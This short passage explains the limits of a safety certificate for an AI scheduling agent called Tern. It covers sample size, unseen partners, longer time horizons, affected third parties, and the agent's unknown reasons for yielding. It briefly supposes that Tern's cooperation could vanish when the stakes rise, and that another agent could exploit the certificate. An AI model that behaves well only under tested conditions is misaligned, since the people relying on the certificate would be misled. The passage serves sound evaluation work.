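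The 1% claim applies to the twelve co-players taken together. Tern met each of them in only about 25 episodes, and 25 episodes without a failure show only that it fails with a given partner less than about 11% of the time. The certificate doesn't cover a thirteenth agent, or a person who answers Tern's messages by hand. An agent whose developer has read the certificate might insist on its own user's favourite time and wait for Tern to give way.

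The certificate's time horizon excludes what happens over a series of meetings, such as a partner who gives way for a month and then stops replying. The group it covers excludes the colleague who loses the meeting room. The certificate also doesn't cover why Tern gives way, which could be out of a habit that disappears when the stakes are higher. If the same company later uses Tern to negotiate the price of the room, Tern will need a new test.
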